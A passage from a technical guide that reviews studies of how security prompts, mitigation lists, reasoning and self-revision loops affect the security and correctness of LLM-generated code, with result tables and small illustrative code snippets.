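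6. If many requirements remain, try giving them in stages. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of 61 tasks when the requirements arrived progressively and 36 when they all came at once. The staged runs may have involved more work in total, and in *SWE-IF* adding instructions one by one improved compliance but cost more correctness on BigCodeBench, so the functional tests should run again after each stage.
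7. In an instruction file, keep only what the agent can't easily find in the project, such as an unusual convention or a slow test suite, and check that the agent actually loads the file.

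## Asking for secure code

A security prompt can leave the model to find the danger by itself, or it can name the danger and even the protection. These are five ways to extend the plain prompt for the upload function:

| Type | Addition to the plain prompt | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Write secure code. | The possible attacks and how to stop them |
| Security role | You are a developer who cares about security. | The same |
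| List of weaknesses | Avoid CWE-22 (path traversal) and CWE-59 (following links). | How to prevent these two |
| Task-specific mitigation | Resolve the path to its final form and reject it if it lies outside the folder. | How to write this in Python |
| Security reasoning | List the ways someone could misuse `name` and how to prevent each. Then write the code. | Attacks and protections, but in writing before the code |

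If models write insecure code mainly because they lack information about weaknesses and how to prevent them, a prompt that lists weaknesses should work better than a reminder to write secure code, and one that gives mitigations should work better still. Mitigations did very well in one study, but lists of weaknesses have often done no better than a reminder.

### Reminders and roles

Tony and colleagues used LLMSecEval, a set of 150 tasks that each invite a particular weakness, and generated one program per task and prompt. They also ran GPT-4 on the 67 tasks that suit C. The table shows the number of findings from Bandit for Python and from CodeQL for C:

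| Prompt | GPT-3, Python | GPT-3.5, Python | GPT-4, Python | GPT-4, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78 | 85 | 109 | 19 |
| Adds the word "secure" | 60 | 70 | 98 | 15 |
| Adds "secure" and a security-expert role | 72 | 83 | 98 | 11 |
| Asks for code that prevents the top CWE weaknesses | 57 | 73 | 67 | 13 |
| Lists measures against the expected weakness | 47 | 81 | 87 | 19 |

The Python totals cover 120 to 149 programs each, because the researchers left out incomplete ones. Every addition to the prompt lowered the count in Python, but the differences were statistically significant only for GPT-4. Much of GPT-4's improvement came from using debug mode less often in Flask, a Python framework for websites. This mode can let a visitor run code on the server. Asking GPT-4 to prevent the top CWE weaknesses reduced debug-mode findings from 54 to 22, while adding the word "secure" reduced them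 only to 48.

The expert role added nothing to the word "secure" for GPT-4 in Python, and the two older models did worse with it than with "secure" alone. A different role did much better in Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*. They gave OpenAI models 202 Python tasks, ten times each. A program counted as vulnerable only if CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analyzer, both found the weakness that the task invited:

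| Addition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Role of a developer who is "very security-aware and avoids weaknesses" | 6.4% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Role of a software security expert | 6.0% | 5.0% | |
| Request for secure Python code | 6.9% | 4.2% | |
| Request to avoid all CWEs | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Description of the expected weakness | 7.3% | 5.5% | |
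| Warning that insecure code will lead to a fine | 7.7% | 5.8% | |

Giving GPT-4o the role of a security-aware developer cut the share of vulnerable programs it wrote by 56%. The instruction to avoid weaknesses that comes with this role may matter more than the role itself. On GPT-4o mini, the expert role without such an instruction did worse than a simple request for secure code.

The 56% covers only the weakness that each task was likely to produce. Total findings from either scanner fell by 14%, from 1.27 to 1.09 per GPT-4o program. The scanners also miss many weaknesses. When Bruni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include the weakness on purpose, both scanners found it in only 18.8% of programs.

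Correctness was tested on GPT-4o mini, where the role had cut vulnerable programs by 47%. The model's pass@1 on HumanEval hardly changed, at 86.77% without the role and 86.65% with it. But the scanners found no vulnerabilities in any of the HumanEval programs, so the role had little to change. The result doesn't show whether programs for security-sensitive tasks still worked with the role.

Mentioning production in a request for secure code seems to have substantially reduced the number of security findings. When asked to examine the code line by line and make every line secure, GPT-4o mini wrote programs with an average of 1.10 findings each. With a similar request to make every line secure "for production", the average was 0.78. GPT-4o showed the same pattern (1.05 and 0.82). The models may have turned off debug mode because the prompt mentioned production, but the paper doesn't break these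 findings down by weakness.

### Smaller effects in later tests

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested a more detailed instruction on 50 tasks and five models, telling them to follow security best practices, protect against integer overflow, and write production-ready code. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 of 250) to 60.8% (152 of 250). Mistral Large wrote six fewer vulnerable programs, GPT-4o four fewer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same number, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote one more. Each model wrote only one program per task with each prompt, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

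Blain and Noiseux found much higher vulnerability rates than Bruni and colleagues did, partly because of the tasks and partly because of the analyzer. Blain and Noiseux, who founded Cobalt AI, scored the programs with their own tool, COBALT. It combines pattern matching with Z3, a solver that searches for input values that would trigger a flaw.

Researchers usually write such tasks to provoke vulnerabilities, so the results may not carry over to ordinary requests. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *WildCode Revisited*, used 1,126 real requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. In all of them, the static analyzer OpenGrep had flagged ChatGPT's original code. The researchers sent the requests to five newer models with one of these additions:

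- "Act as a security researcher."
- "This code has a security issue."
- A list of the problems that OpenGrep had found.

The score was the average severity of the findings, with 5 points for a severe one, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a minor one, so it ignores how many findings there are. Suppose a program has one severe flaw and nine minor ones, for an average of 1.4. If a better prompt removes the nine minor flaws, the average rises to 5, although the program is now safer.

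The list of problems gave the lowest average severity on most models. Command A, for example, scored 1.80 with the list and 2.09 with the role. But the list's scores didn't differ significantly from those for the original request, and the same tool, OpenGrep, supplied the list and scored the new code. The additions to the prompt changed the types of vulnerability only slightly (Cramér's V of 0.12).

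Real users rarely ask about security. In 1,214 English conversations with flagged code, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found only six follow-up messages about secure coding. Most people therefore get the code a model writes when the prompt doesn't mention security.

### Naming weaknesses or prescribing protections

Two studies from the same research group, both published in May 2026, come closest to comparing a list of weaknesses with a list of mitigations. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, tested the list of weaknesses. Their method works in three steps:

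1. The model sorts the task into one or more of 16 categories, such as cryptography or file handling.
2. A program looks up the CWEs that belong to those categories.
3. The model receives the task with this list and instructions to understand the problem, consider the listed weaknesses, write the code, review it line by line and produce a corrected version.

The researchers compared this prompt with a plain prompt, a request for secure code, and the same instructions without the list. They ran 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding up their results for SonarQube, another static analyzer, gives these totals:

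| Prompt | Findings | Programs with a finding, of 4,000 | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 202 | 161 | 123,194 |
| Reminder | 241 | 175 | 133,314 |
| Security reasoning | 228 | 181 | 136,284 |
| Security reasoning with CWE list | 258 | 203 | 147,057 |

The plain prompt did best, and the most informative prompt did worst. Kharma and colleagues report no significant differences, but they tested each model and language separately. In those tests, only 3 to 19 of 200 programs had a finding, so only a very large effect could have reached significance. Comparing those two prompts' totals, 161 and 203, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The difference would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of three prompts with the plain one, and the test treats repeated runs of the same tasks as independent. The safest conclusion is that the list didn't help.

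The paper concludes that the list mainly changed which weaknesses appeared. In C, findings about race conditions rose from 3 to 13, while findings about memory bounds fell from 11 to 7. The researchers measured the overall shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes of weaknesses and about 0.69 for mixes with nothing in common. Python had the largest average shift, at 0.15, but its plain-prompt mixes are based on only four or five findings per model. Two samples that small usually differ even if the prompt has no effect.

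The companion study, *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues, 2026), replaced warnings with instructions. Its prompt combines general security rules, mitigations for the type of task, and a checklist for the programming language. For an encryption task, where the earlier prompt could warn against weak algorithms, the new one recommends a specific strong algorithm, AES-256-GCM, and includes instructions for generating the random values it needs. The checklist for C includes initializing pointers and checking array bounds.

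They ran this prompt on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same 200 tasks and the 150 from LLMSecEval. These are the SonarQube findings for all three models together:

| Tasks | Plain | Reminder | Security reasoning | Reasoning with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, C | 52 | 63 | 67 | 31 |
| 200 tasks, Java | 27 | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| 200 tasks, Python | 13 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
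| LLMSecEval, C | 11 | 15 | 18 | 1 |
| LLMSecEval, Java | 53 | 31 | 9 | 3 |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

With mitigations, findings fell from 92 to 39 on the 200 tasks and from 73 to 4 on LLMSecEval. On the 200 tasks, findings in Claude's code fell the most, from 46 to 14, while those in GPT-5's code fell only from 22 to 17. Two weaknesses account for most of the drop. Findings about weak cryptographic algorithms fell from 35 to 7, and those about certificate checks in C fell from 25 to 6. A short instruction can state the right choice in both cases.

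The two studies don't prove that mitigations work better than a list of weaknesses. The models in the mitigation study were newer and could write 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 4,096, and they weren't tested with the earlier CWE list. But newer models alone can't explain the improvement, because a reminder and generic security reasoning didn't reduce the findings in their code on the 200 tasks. It's also unclear which part of the prompt helped, since the researchers always used the general rules, mitigations and checklist together.

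The mitigation study also reports no functional tests. A program that leaves out the risky operation would count as an improvement.

### Reasoning about security before writing code

Most security reasoning prompts also ask for secure code, so the reminder is the baseline in this table. The percentages are shares of vulnerable programs, and the other figures are numbers of findings:

| Experiment | Plain | Reminder | Reasoning and reminder |
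|---|---|---|---|
| Tony and colleagues, GPT-3, Python | 78 | 60 | 57 |
| Tony and colleagues, GPT-3.5, Python | 85 | 70 | 65 |
| Tony and colleagues, GPT-4, Python | 109 | 98 | 80 |
| Tony and colleagues, GPT-4, C | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Bruni and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Bruni and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Kharma and colleagues, 2024 models | 202 | 241 | 228 |
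| Kharma and colleagues, 2025 models, 200 tasks | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Kharma and colleagues, 2025 models, LLMSecEval | 73 | 54 | 34 |

Reasoning prompts did better than the reminder in every row, but usually only slightly. The reasoning prompts differ considerably. Tony and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" and then asked for the final secure program, while Kharma and colleagues told the models to identify security considerations before writing the code.

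The large drop on LLMSecEval comes from Claude's Java programs, which had 46 findings with the plain prompt, 28 with the reminder and 6 with reasoning. Uncaught exceptions in web code made up 24 of the 46, and reasoning eliminated all of them. All other combinations of model and language together had 27 findings with the plain prompt, 26 with the reminder and 28 with reasoning.

In C, reasoning seems to have made the 2025 models' code less secure. Findings rose from 52 to 67 on the 200 tasks and from 11 to 18 on LLMSecEval. Kharma and colleagues suggest that reasoning without concrete guidance leads models to make more design decisions and to choose insecure defaults when making them.

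The types of finding point to a different explanation. Some programs try to erase a secret key from memory before releasing the memory:

```c
memset(key, 0, key_len);
free(key);
```

A compiler may delete the first line, because nothing reads the memory afterwards. SonarQube reports this as a weakness, but it reports nothing if a program never tries to erase the key. On the 200 tasks, the plain prompt led to no such findings, the reminder to 7 and reasoning to 13. Without these findings, the totals for C would be 52, 56 and about 54, which removes almost all of the increase. Programs that try and fail to erase the key are no less secure for it than the plain programs, which don't try. The researchers make this argument about their own prompt, which led to 9 such findings, but they still treat the increase with generic reasoning as a loss of security.

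Race conditions are a more serious side effect. Their number rose from 5 with the plain prompt to 13 with either the reminder or reasoning, and was still 10 with mitigations. A program that checks a file before opening it gives an attacker time to replace the file between the two steps. The corrected upload function also has this weakness, though it matters only if an attacker can change files in the folder.

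### Why security prompts miss vulnerabilities

One explanation is that a reminder doesn't identify where the flaw will arise, so the model adds protections that have little to do with it. Tony and colleagues found some programs whose only new protection was error handling, and others that had functions with names such as `secure_ping()` but unchanged code inside. In a task that only required copying data, GPT-3.5 hashed the data first. The success of mitigations also fits this explanation.

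But telling the model where the flaw will arise isn't enough. On GPT-4o mini, describing the expected weakness reduced it by 28%, compared with 46% for a general request for secure code. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% more programs had the weakness when the prompt described it. Telling a model what to do about a weakness may help more than naming it.

Naming one weakness could also draw the model's attention away from others, making the named weakness rarer and the others more common. In experiments by Tony and colleagues, GPT-4's hard-coded passwords rose from 21 to 29 when prompts included measures against the expected weakness. But GPT-3.5's rose only from 24 to 26, and GPT-3's fell from 10 to 9.

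Bruni and colleagues' results count against this explanation. On GPT-4o mini, describing the weakness reduced total findings from 1.27 to 1.19 per program, so other weaknesses didn't cancel the gain. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the named weakness became more common while total findings fell from 0.56 to 0.48, the opposite of what a shift in attention would produce.

Finally, some insecure coding patterns may be so common in training data that a general instruction doesn't override them. In the experiments by Tony and colleagues, Bandit reported 20 findings for operating-system command injection in GPT-4's Python programs with the plain prompt, and between 18 and 25 with the security prompts in the tables above. But many of these tasks require running a command with the user's input, and Bandit can flag such a call even when the program makes it safely. The similar counts could therefore reflect Bandit's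 rule as well as the patterns GPT-4 learned.

Memory allocation is the clearest example in *Broken by Default*. Models often reserved space for n whole numbers like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If n is 2³⁰ + 1 and each number takes 4 bytes, the program needs 2³² + 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result wraps around to 4, so the program reserves space for one number and then writes more than a billion. The security prompt included an explicit request for protection against integer overflow, but Blain and Noiseux report that the prompt hardly changed the rate of memory-allocation flaws.

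They count this pattern as proven exploitable because Z3 finds a value of n that causes the overflow. The proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but on a 64-bit system C normally calculates this size with 64 bits, and the same value causes no overflow. Some of the flaws may therefore be harmless on current computers, though the researchers did reproduce four memory faults in test programs. Either way, the models don't seem to have followed the instruction reliably.

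Lack of knowledge is probably not the reason. When Blain and Noiseux gave the models 89 of their own programs with proven flaws to review, the models recognized 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The test included no secure programs, so it doesn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. A more specific instruction might work better, such as to allocate arrays with `calloc(n, sizeof(int))`, which checks the multiplication for overflow in current C libraries, but the experiment tested only the general warning about overflow.

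## When security instructions break working programs

A security prompt can reduce the number of vulnerable programs by making code safer or by making fewer programs work. Several research teams have tested whether code written under security prompts works correctly, and most of them tested its security as well. They disagree about whether asking for security makes code less correct.

### What a longer security instruction costs a coding agent

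In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for 100 open-source Python projects. For each task, they took the version of a project just before a commit that fixed a vulnerability, then had an agent delete the vulnerable feature and write a request for it that doesn't mention security. The project's existing tests check whether the new code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. Five engineers reviewed the security tests and revised those that would have rejected other secure solutions.

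The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a coding agent, with Claude 4 Sonnet and three prompts:

- **Reminder:** follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.
- **Self-chosen weaknesses:** the reminder, plus a list of CWEs. The agent has to pick the most relevant ones before it writes code, and save its choice in a file.
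- **True weakness:** the reminder, plus the CWE that the original developers' code contained.

These are the results, with the paper's percentages converted to numbers of tasks:

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) | 84 | 80 |
| Self-chosen weaknesses | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) | 66 | 93 |
| True weakness | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) | 75 | 83 |

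When the agent chose the weaknesses itself, the number of working but insecure programs fell by 18, but secure programs rose by only 5 and failures rose by 13. Supplying the true weakness gave 6 more secure programs and 3 more failures. The paper's introduction says that these strategies reduce correctness by 7 points, but only the self-chosen list reduced it that much.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each task's results under the reminder and the self-chosen list. With the list, insecure solutions became secure more often, but secure solutions also stopped working more often. They suggest that the agent defends better against attacks but focuses so much on security that it misses functional requirements or edge cases. The agent's choice of weaknesses may have added to the distraction. It picked an average of 7.2 per task, although the tasks involve only 1.1, and about nine in ten of its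 picks were not the weakness being tested.

Part of this change could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report a repeated run with the reminder, which would help show how much the results vary. A gain of 5 secure programs would not be statistically significant in an exact McNemar test, even if no task went from secure to insecure. The loss of 13 working programs would be significant only if fewer than about 40 tasks switched between working and not working.

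Every prompt in the experiment also includes a security reminder. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more to the reminder, not how the reminder itself affects correctness.

### General reminders on smaller tasks

BaxBench compares a plain prompt with a reminder to follow security best practices and with a prompt that names the vulnerabilities possible in each task. Vero and colleagues consider the last prompt unrealistic, because a user would have to foresee every vulnerability, and treat it as an upper bound on security. They conclude that security requirements make coding more complex and lead to tradeoffs between security and correctness.

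*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect on 105 functions from 30 Java projects. The plain prompt contains a description of the function and one worked example. The security prompt adds five guidelines, one of which is to validate all inputs against whitelists and reject anything not listed. The projects' unit tests check whether the generated code works. CodeQL checks it for security problems, and a panel of language models classifies each alert as real or false.

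| Model | Working, plain → guidelines | Working and secure, plain → guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.2% → 9.5% | 4.8% → 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% → 12.4% | 3.8% → 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.2% → 16.2% | 5.7% → 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% → 12.4% | 5.7% → 5.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4% → 11.4% | 5.7% → 4.8% |
| Average | 13.0% → 12.4% | 5.1% → 5.7% |

According to the abstract, such guidelines often lead to compilation failures and harm correctness. The table shows a sizable loss only for Claude, which fell from 17 working functions to 10. Even that loss could not be statistically significant after a correction for testing five models. Across all models, working functions fell from 68 to 65, while those that were also secure rose from 27 to 30. Wang and colleagues give no count of the compilation failures, some of which may have affected functions that would have failed their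 tests anyway.

Missing context mattered more than the guidelines did. The average share of working functions rose from 13.0% to 19.1% when the researchers left out the guidelines and added related code from the same project, which they found with a text search.

Siddeeq and colleagues found almost no change in correctness on the 185 small tasks of *CodeAssay*. The line counts in this table cover the 120 tasks that every model solved with both prompts:

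| Model | Tasks solved, standard → security | Average lines of code, standard → security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 143 → 139 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 161 → 166 | 16.4 → 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 169 → 169 | 21.1 → 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 176 → 177 | 20.6 → 28.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 179 → 175 | 20.5 → 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 183 → 181 | 18.0 → 35.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 183 → 182 | 20.5 → 32.3 |

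The seven models together solved 1,194 of 1,295 tasks with the standard prompt and 1,189 with the security prompt. None of the changes was significant. With the security prompt, the programs had more branches, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote twice as much code for the same tasks. *CodeAssay* has no security tests, so it can't measure whether the extra code makes the programs more secure.

### Why the findings can both hold

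The experiments tested different instructions. *CodeAssay* added a short security instruction to a prompt that had none, while the agent in SusVibes already had a reminder and then received a long list and an extra task. A general reminder could have almost no effect on correctness while a longer procedure lowers it by several points. RealSec-bench is consistent with this, since its five guidelines barely changed the average. BaxBench's conclusion fits less well, unless most of the drop there came from naming the vulnerabilities.

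Task size probably matters too. If a security instruction led to one additional mistake per thousand lines of new code, the chance of such a mistake would be 2% for a 20-line program, about the average length of the *CodeAssay* reference solutions, and 16% for a 175-line feature. Larger features are also harder for the agent. With the reminder, it produced working code for 66.9% of the SusVibes tasks that required changes to one file, but only 30.3% of those that required changes to more than two. Zhao and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other two prompts, so nobody has tested directly whether a security instruction breaks code more often on larger tasks.

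The tests also differ in how likely they are to expose a broken program. *CodeAssay* typically scores a program with five hidden tests, while SusVibes has an average of 67 functional tests per task. If a security check wrongly refused 5% of valid inputs, five tests with different inputs would expose the error 23% of the time, and 67 would expose it 97% of the time. The chance for SusVibes may be lower, because many of its tests may not send any input to the new feature.

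*CodeAssay* also gives the model more help. The prompt includes the function's signature and about half of the tests, and the model can try once to repair a program that fails those tests. If an overly strict check or a changed interface causes a visible test to fail, the model could therefore fix it before scoring. SWE-agent can also run its code, but it can't see the tests that decide its score.

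The effect of security instructions on correctness seems to depend more on the type of task and the help the model gets than on the model's strength. The strongest models in *CodeAssay* solved nearly every task with either prompt, so their scores could fall but hardly rise, and each solved only one or two fewer tasks with the security prompt. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, solved five more tasks with the security prompt. In RealSec-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score with the plain prompt and the largest drop with the guidelines.

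### How a security instruction can break a program

Suppose a user adds "validate all inputs" to the request for the upload function, and the model returns this:

```python
import re

def read_upload(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.[a-z]{3}", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid file name")
    return (UPLOADS / name).read_bytes()
```

The pattern allows names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, followed by a dot and exactly three lowercase letters. It blocks `../../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd` and accepts `report.txt`, so a tester who tries only these names will conclude that the function is correct and secure. But the pattern also rejects `summer photo.jpg`, `archive.tar.gz` and `scan.jpeg`, which the insecure version could read. The version that resolves the path before checking it blocks the same attacks and accepts all three files.

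A similar conflict appears in a BaxBench scenario where a calculator server has to return 5 for `3 + 4 - 2` but reject `10**10**10`, which could occupy the machine for a very long time. Vero and colleagues test both, so a server that accepts only digits would pass the security test but fail the functional one.

Refusing valid input is only one way to break a program, and the evidence for each way varies:

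| What goes wrong | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The code refuses valid input. | A filter rejects file names with spaces. | Plausible, but none of these studies counts it. |
| The code needs a library that isn't available. | A Java function calls an escaping tool that the project doesn't include. | Wang and colleagues report compilation failures but not their causes. |
| The code changes its interface or its output. | The upload function requires a second argument for the permitted folder. | One documented case: GPT-3.5 hashed data that it was only supposed to copy. |
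| The model neglects the feature. | An agent handles seven weaknesses and forgets an edge case. | Zhao and colleagues propose this, and their task-by-task results are consistent with it. |
| The code no longer performs the risky operation. | The function that should read a file is empty. | Dai and colleagues counted such cases by hand. |

The prompts in RealSec-bench create a particular risk that the model will use unavailable libraries. One guideline calls for vetted cryptographic libraries, but the model is allowed to write only one function, with no helper methods. If that function calls a class that the surrounding file doesn't import, the code won't compile. The same restriction makes it awkward to clean text before writing it to a log, and failure to do so is the security problem in 56% of the tasks. The plain prompt has the restriction too, but it gives the model less reason to add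 such code.

The best-documented failure, removing the risky operation, comes from dedicated secure-coding techniques, most of which don't rely on the prompt alone. Of the four that Dai and colleagues studied, SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model, CodeGuard+ steers its choice of tokens and adds hints to the prompt, and PromSec only rewrites the prompt. The researchers also found programs that lacked necessary imports, and answers that repeated a word such as "task". Dai, Xu and Tao report in a 2026 summary of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, that many of the techniques cut the base model's performance by more than half.

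CodeGuard+ shows that a security technique doesn't have to reduce correctness. On BigCodeBench, it raised the share of working programs for three of five open models, and for two of them it also clearly raised the share that were both working and secure. Its hints are specific, such as telling the model to use `snprintf`, a C function that limits how much text a program writes to memory. But the comparison favored CodeGuard+ because the researchers chose its hints based on the flaws the analyzers had found in the base model's code.

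### How to recognize a real gain

The share of working programs that are secure is a tempting measure, but it can rise while the number of useful programs falls. PromSec's results on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench are an example. Here, a program counts as secure if none of three analyzers reports a problem:

| Model | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working | Secure share of working programs |
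|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 430 | 259 | 451 | 62% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 406 | 121 | 613 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 367 | 212 | 561 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with PromSec | 279 | 82 | 779 | 77% |

For both models, the secure share rose to 77%, but fewer programs were both secure and working. With GPT-4o, 72 of the 430 secure and working programs stopped working and 2 became insecure. At least 50 other tasks gained a secure and working program, but these gains didn't make up for the losses.

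Most of the programs that PromSec is known to have broken therefore had no reported flaw originally. PromSec rewrites a prompt only in response to a reported flaw, so its repairs can't easily explain why these programs broke. Variation between runs may explain some of the failures, or PromSec's setup may have differed from the baseline in some other way.

A tester can find out where an apparent gain comes from in these steps:

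1. Put every task into one of three groups under each prompt: working and secure, working but insecure, or not working. Then count the moves between groups. A move from working but insecure to working and secure is a security gain. A move from working but insecure to not working is a loss of function, even if an analyzer now reports nothing.
2. Calculate the secure-and-correct rate over all tasks. Zhao and colleagues also compare security on only the tasks that work under every prompt. This shows whether working code became safer, but it leaves out the programs that a prompt broke, so it can't replace the overall rate.
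3. Compare two runs of the baseline prompt in the same way, to see how many moves chance alone produces.
4. Add valid but unusual inputs to the functional tests, such as file names with spaces, accents or two dots. Write them before looking at any generated code, and confirm that a secure reference solution accepts them.
5. Check that the program still performs the risky operation. For the upload function, that means a test has to receive the actual contents of a file.
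6. Confirm that the required security test itself passed. In Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning*, the security company describes a SusVibes run that the scoring software wrongly marked as secure. The task allowed up to three failed functional tests, and the software only counted failures. It found two and accepted the program, although one of them was the required security test. The SusVibes team has since released a strengthened dataset. When a prompt's whole benefit is five or six tasks, a few errors like this could create it or hide it.

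## Asking the model to review and revise its code

A revision strategy asks the model to write a draft, find faults in it, and then improve it, whereas most of the strategies so far are meant to produce a correct program on the first attempt. Revision can remove vulnerabilities, but it can also break programs that had no faults.

### Criticize, rewrite, repeat

Two papers from March 2023 introduced the best-known versions. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, proposed Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI):

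1. The model answers the request.
2. A second prompt asks it to find problems with the answer.
3. A third prompt asks it to improve the answer based on those problems.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until outside feedback confirms the answer or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop. Its prompts include worked examples of specific criticism, and each rewrite draws on all earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop ends when the model reports that nothing needs to change, or after four rounds. Neither paper tested whether the loop makes programs more correct. The code tasks in *Self-Refine* were to make programs faster and more readable.

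For the upload function, the second prompt could be "Review the following answer and find security problems with it", followed by the insecure draft. Suppose the model points out that `name` may contain `../`, and that a huge file could exhaust the server's memory. Asked to improve the draft, it returns this:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    path = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS.resolve()):
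        raise ValueError("outside the upload folder")
    if path.stat().st_size > 1_000_000:
        raise ValueError("file too large")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The first check stops path traversal. The second rejects every file over 1 MB, a limit that nobody asked for. A test with a small file would pass before and after the revision, so it would not detect the new limit.

### What one round gains and costs

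RCI reduced security findings on every model in two studies. The figures for Tony and colleagues are Bandit findings in Python code, and those for Bruni and colleagues are shares of vulnerable programs after one round:

| Model | Study | Plain prompt | Best other strategy | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Tony and colleagues | 78 | 47 | 56 |
| GPT-3.5 | Tony and colleagues | 85 | 65 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | Tony and colleagues | 109 | 67 | 38 |
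| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Bruni and colleagues | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Bruni and colleagues | 7.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | Bruni and colleagues | 7.4% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

On GPT-4o, RCI removed 64.7% of the vulnerabilities. The security-aware role removed a fairly similar share, but it left 1.09 findings of any kind per program, compared with 0.40 for RCI. In Tony and colleagues' experiments, only GPT-4's improvement was statistically significant. Its programs grew from 17 to 40 lines on average, and the researchers checked by hand, not with tests, that the programs did what the task required.

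When Bruni and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, one round of RCI lowered pass@1 from 86.77% to 76.65%. With ten programs for each of 164 tasks, the number of working programs fell from 1,423 to 1,257. Since RCI revised the programs from the plain prompt, it must have broken at least 166 that worked. The original programs had no detected vulnerabilities, so revising them brought no measurable security gain. Pass@10 barely changed (95.12% to 94.51%), so the model could still solve almost all the tasks, but less reliably.

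The 64.7% and the ten-point loss come from different models and different tasks, so they don't show how many programs ended up both secure and correct. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured both on the same programs. These are their results for Self-Refine on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks:

| Model | Working | Working and secure |
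|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3% → 89.5% | 52.5% → 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% → 58.0% | 34.7% → 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 72.6% → 71.2% | 31.5% → 31.5% |

DeepSeek's gain in the last column is statistically significant, but Qwen2.5-72B's loss is not. However, RiskyPy uses a language model to score both function and security, and its scores matched those of two human experts on only 74% and 72% of a sample. On two benchmarks with executable tests, Self-Refine changed the secure-and-correct rate by at most 1.2 points for any model.

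### Ten rounds on programs that start out secure

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which static analyzers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. The programs did security-critical work such as checking login tokens, building database queries and hashing passwords. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row with each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 revised programs, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. After each round, the researchers searched for vulnerabilities with static analyzers and by hand.

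| Request | Example | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | Support concurrent user sessions. | 158 | 29 | Concurrency |
| Make it more efficient | Reduce the execution time. | 124 | 37 | Memory safety |
| Improve it, with no goal given | "Please improve this code." | 67 | 14 | Input validation |
| Make it more secure | Find and fix any security issues. | 38 | 7 | Cryptography |

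Feature requests led to four times as many vulnerabilities as security requests, though part of the difference is because any new code can introduce vulnerabilities. Efficiency requests led to the most critical vulnerabilities. In one program, GPT-4o removed bounds checks in the first round to make memory allocation faster. In the second round of the vague request, the model removed the parameterized queries that kept user input separate from SQL commands in a database program. Even security requests introduced vulnerabilities, for example when the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own.

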